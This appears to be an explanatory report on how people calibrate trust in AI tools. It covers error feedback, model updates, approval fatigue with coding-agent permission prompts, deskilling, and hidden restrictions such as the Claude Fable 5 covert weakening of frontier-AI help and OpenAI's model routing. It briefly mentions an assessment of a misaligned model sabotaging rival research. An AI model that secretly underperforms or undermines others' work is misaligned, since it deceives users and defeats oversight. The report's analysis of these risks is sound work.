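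The AI's confidence seems to affect how much an error reduces trust. The AI with sensible confidence scores was also wrong about 30% of the time, but its scores were low when it was wrong, and people bet more on it as they learned to use them. Low-confidence errors may therefore do little harm to trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared high-confidence errors with low-confidence correct answers, not with low-confidence errors.

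Newer experiments show less sign of an overreaction. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool with their own prompt and earn 50 cents if it worked. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If a participant's chance of success matched the tool's record, the opportunity was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Its value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, while bids fell by only 6. The low bids after one failure may mean people doubted their own prompts. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference. Participants didn't see the results of their own prompts until the end, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have recovered.

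Outside the laboratory, people report very different reactions to plausible but false answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 LLM users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 49% said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Other respondents trusted answers less when more was at stake. One accepted everything when a mistake didn't matter, but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be right.

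The kind of error may matter too. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) said they would be more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a hallucination or a biased answer.

A bad experience doesn't necessarily teach people to use a system better. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 182 students who used ChatGPT for course quizzes in autumn 2023, when it was still new to many of them. Students whose first attempts went badly often repeated the same pattern on later questions.

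### When an announced update changes the errors

Experience with a system is a good guide to when to trust it only while the system keeps making the same kinds of mistake. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

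Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and she catches them because she checks those cases. The new version makes 20, all on elderly patients, whose cases she doesn't check. The AI makes fewer mistakes, but 20 now reach patients when none did before.

Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in a game where people sorted 150 objects with an AI's help. Players could learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, players earned more than they would have with the old version. When it also introduced errors in new places, they earned less, because they had to relearn where the AI failed.

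Current language models also get some questions wrong after an update that they answered correctly before, even when they improve overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open models. An older version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older versions each solved between 43 and 125, and their successors each failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that the older version had solved.

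The losses can be smaller between neighbouring versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, 2.3% of judgements got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, 4.8% got worse with that prompt and 11.5% with another, so the effect of an update also depends on how people prompt the model.

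Users may have built their working methods around how an older model behaves. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), researchers had tuned their prompts so that GPT-4o could interview survey participants. When OpenAI released GPT-5, they tried it with the same prompts, but it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they stayed with GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the replacement of GPT-4o and found that about 13% mentioned this kind of practical dependence. Some users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and found GPT-5 unreliable for complex work. People who post complaints aren't typical users, and disliking a new model doesn't show that it is less accurate.

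People can know they have something to relearn only if the company tells them that its product has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled with the old model, but they began to experiment again with the new one, much as new users do. However, they had chosen to switch, so they may have been unusually curious.

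Other users may assume that newer means better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A notice that the model has changed can help repair trust after failures, but the doctor would also need to know that the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

### Which everyday tasks provide feedback

Everyday tasks differ in how soon and how clearly users find out whether an answer was right.

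| Task | When the outcome appears | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Within seconds | Clear if the program crashes or fails a test |
| Answering a health question | After days or years | Unclear, because many illnesses pass without treatment |
| Summarising a legal document | When someone reads the original or a dispute arises | Clear, but many users never get that far |
| Giving personal advice | Possibly never | Often no single right answer |

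Code provides the best feedback, but a program that runs can still be wrong. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, a newer model had to count the collisions when n cars drive towards n others, and it wrote n(n − 1)/2 instead of n². With three cars on each side, the program would report three collisions instead of nine, with no error message. A programmer who tests the result will learn that the model makes such mistakes, but one who only checks that the program runs may come to trust the model more.

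Someone who follows a chatbot's advice for a cough and recovers in a week can't tell whether the advice helped. Their trust may grow anyway, and the chatbot may later misjudge a symptom that does need a doctor. A test result or a clinician's diagnosis would be much better feedback.

A user could check each statement in a legal summary against the document, but most people ask for a summary to avoid reading the original. They are especially unlikely to notice a missing clause. A tenant may renew her lease three times before she needs the repairs clause that the chatbot left out, and by then the company may have replaced the model that wrote the summary.

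People may judge personal advice by how they feel afterwards, and that feedback can be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship improved people's mood in the moment more than conversations with one designed to avoid a relationship. The benefit faded with repeated use and did not lead to better psychological or social health. A user who judged the AI by her mood after each conversation would have overestimated how much it was helping her.

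Experience is therefore likely to calibrate trust when a person does the same kind of task often, quickly gets a clear result and keeps using the same version of the system. Programming with good tests comes close to meeting these conditions. For most health, legal and personal questions, users have to look for feedback themselves.

The shop owner could check a random sample of ten of her chatbot's tax answers for $250. If the chatbot gets one in five answers wrong, she has about an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If she finds two, the formula lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 87.5%, and she will know that leaving answers unchecked costs her more than checking them. She would have to repeat the check with a new sample whenever the company announced a new model.

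## How long use affects the skill and habit of checking

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours, but people use AI at work for months or years. Over that time they may stop checking its output because they rarely find an error. They may also lose the skill that checking requires, and people who are new to a job may never acquire it. These are separate problems. A programmer who has only lost the habit could start checking again right away, while one who can't read the code would have to learn how first.

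### The cost of checking

The shop owner's rule for when to check an answer assumes that a check always finds the error if there is one. Without this assumption, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss from an undetected error and k is the cost of the check.

For the shop owner, L is $400 and k is $25. Suppose for now that her checks find every error. As long as the chatbot gets one in five tax questions wrong, she should check every answer. If a new model gets only one in 50 wrong, the left side drops from $80 to $8 and she can stop checking. Over 1,000 questions, she would miss all 20 errors and lose $8,000, but she would save $25,000 in checking.

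This changes if a few errors are far more expensive. Suppose that with either model, one answer in 1,000 also contains a mistake that would cost her $30,000, such as telling her that she doesn't need to register for a tax she owes. These mistakes add $30 to the expected loss per answer, bringing it to $38 with the new model, so she should keep checking. But she has an 82% chance of getting through her first 200 questions without seeing one. If that happens and she judges by the errors she has seen, she will estimate the expected loss at $8 and stop checking.

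A more reliable AI system can make people less likely to catch rare, serious errors, because it removes the small ones that gave them a reason to check. For example, a user might miss a $30,000 mistake after switching to a more reliable model. She would have caught it with the old model, because its frequent small errors made her check everything.

Losing skill reduces d, the chance that a check finds an error. If the chatbot gets one in ten answers wrong, a check that always finds the error is worth $40. If the shop owner has forgotten so much tax law that she would notice only half the errors, the same check is worth $20, which is less than it costs her. It then makes sense for her to stop checking, but she loses the practice that might have kept her skill up.

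### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask its user's permission before taking actions such as running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and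 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Habituation would produce a decline like this. But more than 80% of testers approved the command even early in the session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. They may already have had the habit of approving requests, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own work. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly.

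The decline could also mean either that the testers became worse at telling safe commands from unsafe ones or that they became more willing to approve any command. If they approved 97% of safe commands throughout, their discrimination (d′) would have fallen from about 0.93 early in a session to 0.24 after 50 requests. But if their approval of safe commands rose from 97% to 99.5% over the same period, d′ would have stayed at about 0.93. To know which happened, researchers also need the approval rate for safe commands at each stage.

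People may also check one part of an agent's work carefully and approve another with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an agent can read a file of passwords or delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

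In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relied on self-reports and was not designed to have a representative sample.

### Losing a skill

Some of the best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can point out suspicious spots as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, August 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, covering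 1,443 patients.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 105 for that drop. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues had considered that AI might either train doctors or let their skills decay. The result points towards decay, but three months seems a short time for a doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have searched less attentively because they were used to the AI pointing things out. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected overreliance was part of the cause. The study also compared different patients at different times, so other changes at the centres could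 have contributed.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets it as a sign that doctors learn from working with AI over the long term.

### Learning a skill with AI's help

The endoscopists could already do the job before they started using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were still learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

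The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (p = .01), and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), the skill people need to check code written by AI. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the participants by how they had used the assistant.

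| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
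| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who left the checking to the assistant scored lowest. The two who scored highest also let the assistant write their code, but then worked to understand it. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered months later.

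*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern. In it, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from a chatbot, then two more endgames alone. The researchers had given the chatbot the best move each time, and it would reveal the move if asked.

People who more often asked the chatbot for the solution did better while they had its help (a correlation of 0.38) but worse afterwards (−0.22). People who more often explained their own thinking to it did better afterwards (0.36). This may be because explaining helps people learn, or because people who like to think a problem through tend both to explain more and to do better afterwards. Explaining was unrelated to the few measures of skill taken before the chatbot became available, which makes it less likely that better players just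 explained more.

On average, people who had used the chatbot finished the unaided games with about as many discs as the 100 people who had never had it, but they rated their own success in those games higher. If people feel the same way about work they do with AI, they may see less need to practise.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them ask AI for help with more puzzles, then tested them again without it. Participants asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final test.

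### Six months of AI use

Few researchers have followed people for longer than a single session. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Each time, participants worked on the same four maths problems and could use ChatGPT. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%.

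On the hardest problem, which asked for the most profitable plan within a set of limits, confidence rose sharply but accuracy didn't.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Thought their solution was correct | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Thought they could prove it correct | 66.7% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Gave a correct answer | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |

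This is consistent with people coming to trust AI-assisted work without getting better at checking it, but the evidence is weak. At least 13 people from the second survey were missing from the third, and at least 15 in the second were new, so the change may be due to who took part. The confidence figures seem to rest on very few answers, since 63.6% would fit 7 people out of 11 and 93.8% would fit 15 out of 16. The accuracy figures cover everyone who submitted an answer, who may not be the same people who reported their confidence. One of the paper's tables gives the final accuracy as 13.0%, but the underlying count of 11 correct answers out of 23 works out to 47.8%.

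Anyone who took part more than once had also seen the problem before, which could make them more confident even without AI, and there was no comparison group that didn't use AI. The self-ratings were inconsistent too. By the end, more people thought they could prove their answer to the hardest problem, but the share who felt able to check complex problems in general fell from 65.0% to 59.1%.

Hümmer and colleagues didn't test whether participants could find errors in a solution. They suggest testing this with deliberately flawed AI solutions, which would measure the skill of checking directly.

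### Delegation by experienced users

Usage records cover far more people than any of these studies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code use and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

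Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. This could be calibrated delegation, in which people hand over more because they have learned what the agent does well. Programming suits this approach because a developer can test the result before releasing it.

These figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts who may have approved freely from the start, and Claude Code's settings at the time made everyone begin with manual approval. Users made only 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

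The number of interruptions is also hard to interpret by itself. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this decline as a good sign, and the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, but if good supervision can mean either more or fewer interruptions, the count can't show whether people are being careful.

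Corrections after the fact have the same limitation, because people can object only to problems they notice. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of cases but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. These users were clearly paying some attention, but the records don't show how many problems they missed.

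Researchers could test whether experienced users are delegating well or have become careless by placing harmless but realistic errors in their work, with their consent, at random points over many months. Users who delegate well should check routine actions less but still catch most of the dangerous ones, while careless users should miss more of both. The permissions users grant in advance also offer some evidence. A user who delegates with care might let an agent read project files without asking, but not delete them. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

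Planted errors would show whether people still catch mistakes. To learn why people miss them, researchers would also need to test the same people when they know there are errors to find. Anyone who misses errors at work but finds them in this test has lost the habit of checking, but if they miss them in the test too, they lack the skill.

Neither usage records nor short experiments alone can measure how long use affects checking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, combined the two kinds of evidence by following 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linking them to entrants in supervised contests that ban AI. The results fit the idea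 that these contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising.

Tests without AI are hard to run unsupervised. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did.

### When losing a skill is harmless

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few accountants today could add up a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors, but this rarely matters because calculators are accurate and always available. If an AI tool is as dependable, the time it takes to keep up the old skill might be better spent on something else.

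How available the tool must be depends on what it adds and what people lose. Suppose it improves performance by g when it is on, while performance without it falls by l. If it is on for a share a of the work, people do better overall than before they had it when

a × g > (1 − a) × l

Taken at face value, the six-point fall in the Polish study can be weighed against the gain in detection when AI is on. If that gain were also six points, doctors would have to use AI in more than half of examinations to detect more overall than if they had never used it. If the gain were only two points, they would have to use it in more than three quarters. With a tool that is always on, the loss in unaided detection no longer affects the overall rate.

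The experiment with the dangerous commands supports this argument for one kind of checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. A person clicking through requests would have added very little to the automated check, so people who lose that habit lose little protection as long as the check is running.

The argument is weaker when the remaining errors take an expert to catch. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when those actions make high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who has approved everything for a year, or who learned to program by having an agent write the code, may be badly prepared for that review. In law, medicine and finance, checking an answer can take nearly as much expertise as producing it, so people who lose the skill to do the work can't count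 on still being able to check it.

Somebody must also establish that the tool is dependable in the first place. People came to trust calculators because they could work out the same sums themselves. Users who no longer check can't learn from experience that a system has got worse. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback relied about as much on a chatbot that was always wrong as on one that was always right. Not every user needs to keep the skill of checking, but some people do, and they have to keep testing the system because the company can change it at any time.

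## Hidden changes to AI products

A company can change an AI system, or make it less helpful on some subjects than on others, without any visible difference in the product. Users who don't know about this see only that some answers are worse and have to guess why.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why her small AI model keeps failing during training, and gets a vague answer that doesn't solve the problem. Such an answer has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

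| Cause of the weak answer | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The problem is hard | Spend longer on it or ask an expert |
| The prompt left out something important | Rewrite the prompt |
| A weaker model answered | Try again with a stronger one |
| The company restricts help on this subject | Use another tool or ask the company for access |

A user who can't tell why an AI product gave her a bad answer may spend an afternoon rewriting a prompt that was fine, or blame the company when she had described her question badly. Ready (2026) raised this problem in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. He had trained an AI model to rank search results for his small travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about that model, he wrote, he couldn't know whether Claude was confused, he had given it poor context, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

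### How likely a weak answer is to be a restricted one

The programmer can still estimate the odds. If r is the share of requests that the company secretly weakens and w is the share of ordinary answers that are weak anyway, the chance that a weak answer is a restricted one is

r / (r + (1 − r) × w)

Suppose, using invented rates, that the company restricts its answers to 10% of requests in her field, that every restricted answer is weak, and that 20% of unrestricted answers are also weak. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 get a restricted answer, and 180 of the other 900 get a weak one. A weak answer therefore has a 100/280, or about 36%, chance of being restricted.

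If the company weakens its answers to only 0.03% of all requests, the same formula gives about 0.15%, or one weak answer in 670. Both figures can describe the same product, because if the programmer's field accounts for 0.3% of all requests, weakening 10% of the answers in that field affects 0.03% of the total. The company can then truthfully say that the change affects hardly anyone, even though people in that field have good reason to wonder, each time they get a disappointing answer, whether the change caused it.

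Users also come to doubt answers that weren't weakened. In the example, the company weakened 100 answers but gave the programmer reason to doubt 280. If the weakened answers look as good as the others until she uses them, she has reason to doubt all 1,000.

Experience won't solve this problem for her. If she keeps a record, she will find that 72% of the answers in her field are good, and her trust will be about right on average. But that figure combines unrestricted requests, 80% of which get a good answer, with restricted ones, none of which do. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution because she can't tell the two kinds of request apart.

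### Three levels of disclosure

How much of this confusion remains depends on when and where the company tells people about a restriction:

- It may tell them nothing.
- It may describe the restriction in a long document.
- It may tell the user when the restriction affects a request.

If the company doesn't tell the programmer about a restriction, she has no reason to consider that there might be one. She will blame the problem, her prompt or the model, and may conclude that the model is worse in her field than it is. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, mentions a dispute of this kind from earlier in 2026, when developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code and made it worse.

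A long document helps only the people who read it or hear about it, and they learn that they may be affected but not when. The programmer, who hadn't suspected a restriction, now sees a 36% chance that any given weak answer is a restricted one. Her view is more accurate, but she still can't tell which answers to discard.

If an answer comes with a notice that it was restricted, she knows to look elsewhere. If there is no notice, and she trusts the company to show one every time, she can rule out a restriction and go back to her prompt. She can also learn about the model's real ability from the 180 weak answers that come without a notice.

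### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public, on June 9, 2026. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing one). When a request triggered one of these safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would see a notice.

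The system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks, described a further restriction that the launch post did not mention. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier LLM development (work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them), but less effectively. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). It estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

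If the organisations concerned sent an average amount of traffic, these figures suggest that the restriction would have applied to roughly 30% of their requests or more, since 0.03 is 30% of 0.1. If 20% of ordinary answers were weak, as in the example, at least 68% of the weak answers they received would have been restricted ones. If they sent ten times the average, the restriction would have applied to at least 3% of their requests, and at least 13% of their weak answers would have been restricted ones.

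The launch post could also have misled them. Anthropic wrote there that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. But the hidden restriction didn't cause a switch, so someone who read only the launch post and saw no notice would have assumed she was getting the model's full ability.

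Researchers and developers found the passage within hours, and some accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down within about 48 hours and had revised the card by June 11. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Under the new policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the Claude apps goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a switch to another model.

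News reports muddled the details of the restriction. Anthropic had disclosed it in the card, and the original version did not switch models, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gave the impression that researchers had caught Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not mention the restriction. On November 27, 2026, more than five months after Anthropic dropped the hidden version, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* still described it as current. Readers of that article would have had a new reason to distrust answers that Anthropic had promised not to weaken in secret.

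### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. It also said that it was uncertain how severe these risks were, and that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. It gave a separate reason for hiding the restriction.

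Anthropic hid the restriction because people can probe a safeguard they can see. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, which takes time to get right. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, so it catches fewer harmless ones by mistake, and Anthropic could release the model sooner. The company warned that making the safeguard visible would mean catching more harmless requests while it improved its detection methods.

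This argument is reasonable if judged only by the answers people receive. If hiding a restriction means that it affects one request in 3,000 instead of one in 300, many more people get the model's full ability. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, acknowledged this reasoning but argued that it left out the harm caused by suspicion. In his hypothetical example, a hidden restriction on 0.03% of requests might make people worry about 3% of them, which would be much worse than openly switching 0.3% of requests to Opus 4.8.

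That is 30,000 doubtful answers per million requests with a hidden restriction, compared with 3,000 open switches. On these numbers, hiding the restriction is better only if a doubtful answer harms the user less than about a tenth as much as an open switch. Nobody has measured either harm. A moment's doubt may do very little harm, but if a researcher suspects the model and repeats a week of work, she loses far more than she would have by using Opus 4.8.

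### The critics' replies

Much of the criticism was about secrecy. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on technology, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken research help without telling the user, according to Engadget. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he couldn't trust the best AI model in the world for work in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not switched these requests to another model, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Two days later Anthropic adopted that approach. Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair trust.

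Other critics objected to the restriction itself, which a notice doesn't change. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, which would increase its power over them. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that keeping these abilities in a few hands would slow science. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

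Ball's best-known criticism combined the two. He wrote, as Goldman reports, that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic had both a stated safety concern and a commercial interest in hindering competitors. Either would lead to the same restriction, so outsiders had to judge its motive partly by its behavior. Anthropic had been open about its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but had hidden the one that also protected its business. Lambert took this inconsistency as a sign that the restriction was mainly about Anthropic's competitive position. A company that loses credibility in this way may find it harder to convince people of other risks, including people who have never used its products.

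Thezvi called the original decision a serious mistake but also offered a defence of it: all AI companies train their models to avoid certain subjects, such as sexual or violent material. Users can't see exactly how this affects an answer, and sometimes the companies don't know either. So hidden limits are not new, and the dispute is partly about how much secrecy people will accept.

But the Fable 5 restriction differed from ordinary training in a way that matters for calibrated trust. A weakness that comes from training affects everyone who asks the same kind of question, so independent testers can measure it and warn users. When a company decides request by request who gets weaker help, a published test score may not apply to the person reading it. Anthropic also weakened the help on purpose, whereas ordinary flaws arise despite a company's efforts to make the system useful.

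The same system card made the secrecy look worse, because it assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. While the restriction was hidden, a rival developer who noticed poor work from Fable 5 could not have known whether company policy or misalignment was the cause.

The published reactions come mostly from researchers, developers and commentators, many of whom build AI themselves. They show why people objected, but not how many ordinary users trusted Claude less or stopped using it. Usage figures can't show whether the apology brought people back, because a suspension unrelated to the hidden restriction began just after it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone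 until July 1.

### The price of visible safeguards

Visible safeguards also frustrate people. At launch, Fable 5's visible safeguards were triggered in just under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic admitted that some of the requests they caught were harmless. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of attempts triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. On these tasks, the safeguards reduced Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 by more than two thirds.

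Users who are told about a restriction can report it if they think it is a mistake. Anthropic asked users to report requests that it had flagged by mistake and said it used the reports to improve its detection. Users can't report a restriction they don't notice, so the company has to find those mistakes itself. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the switches triggered by biology questions by about 85%, while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. It is unknown how much user reports contributed to this change, but the size of the cut suggests that the original safeguard had caught many harmless questions.

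### OpenAI's model router

OpenAI had faced two disputes about hidden switching the year before, although it wasn't trying to make answers worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, software that sends each request to one of several models, some fast and cheap, others slower and better at reasoning. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI had described the router in its launch post and system card, but that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model.

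OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router had been broken for part of a day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Someone who first tried GPT-5 that day had no way of knowing this and might never have heard of the router. They would reasonably have concluded that the new model was bad or that they were using it badly.

Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering, and let paying users go back to the older GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* supported showing the model, because people who see the basic version handle a complicated question well may choose it again. The label lets users learn from good and bad answers which model to use. Platformer also noted that users have little reason to let a company choose the model for them, since they expect it to pick the cheapest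 one whenever it can.

The backlash also had causes other than routing. Some users missed GPT-4o's personality, and William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset mainly because GPT-5 didn't feel like a big improvement. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) linked the disappointment to how much AI companies had promised. Falcon also pointed out that outsiders couldn't be sure GPT-4 hadn't used a router too. OpenAI may have attracted more criticism in 2025 partly because it was more open about what it was doing.

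### OpenAI's safety routing

The next dispute was about sensitive conversations. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some of them to reasoning models, as part of its work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. When it began testing this later that month, many paying users were angry to find that another model had replaced the one they had chosen. One complained of "silent overrides" (Nield, *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). Users couldn't turn the feature off, and it wasn't very clear when ChatGPT had switched models.

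Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decided whether to switch models for each message and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. This is more useful to people than a long document because they can check which model wrote a particular answer. But they have to suspect a switch before they think of asking, and someone who is upset is unlikely to wonder which model is replying.

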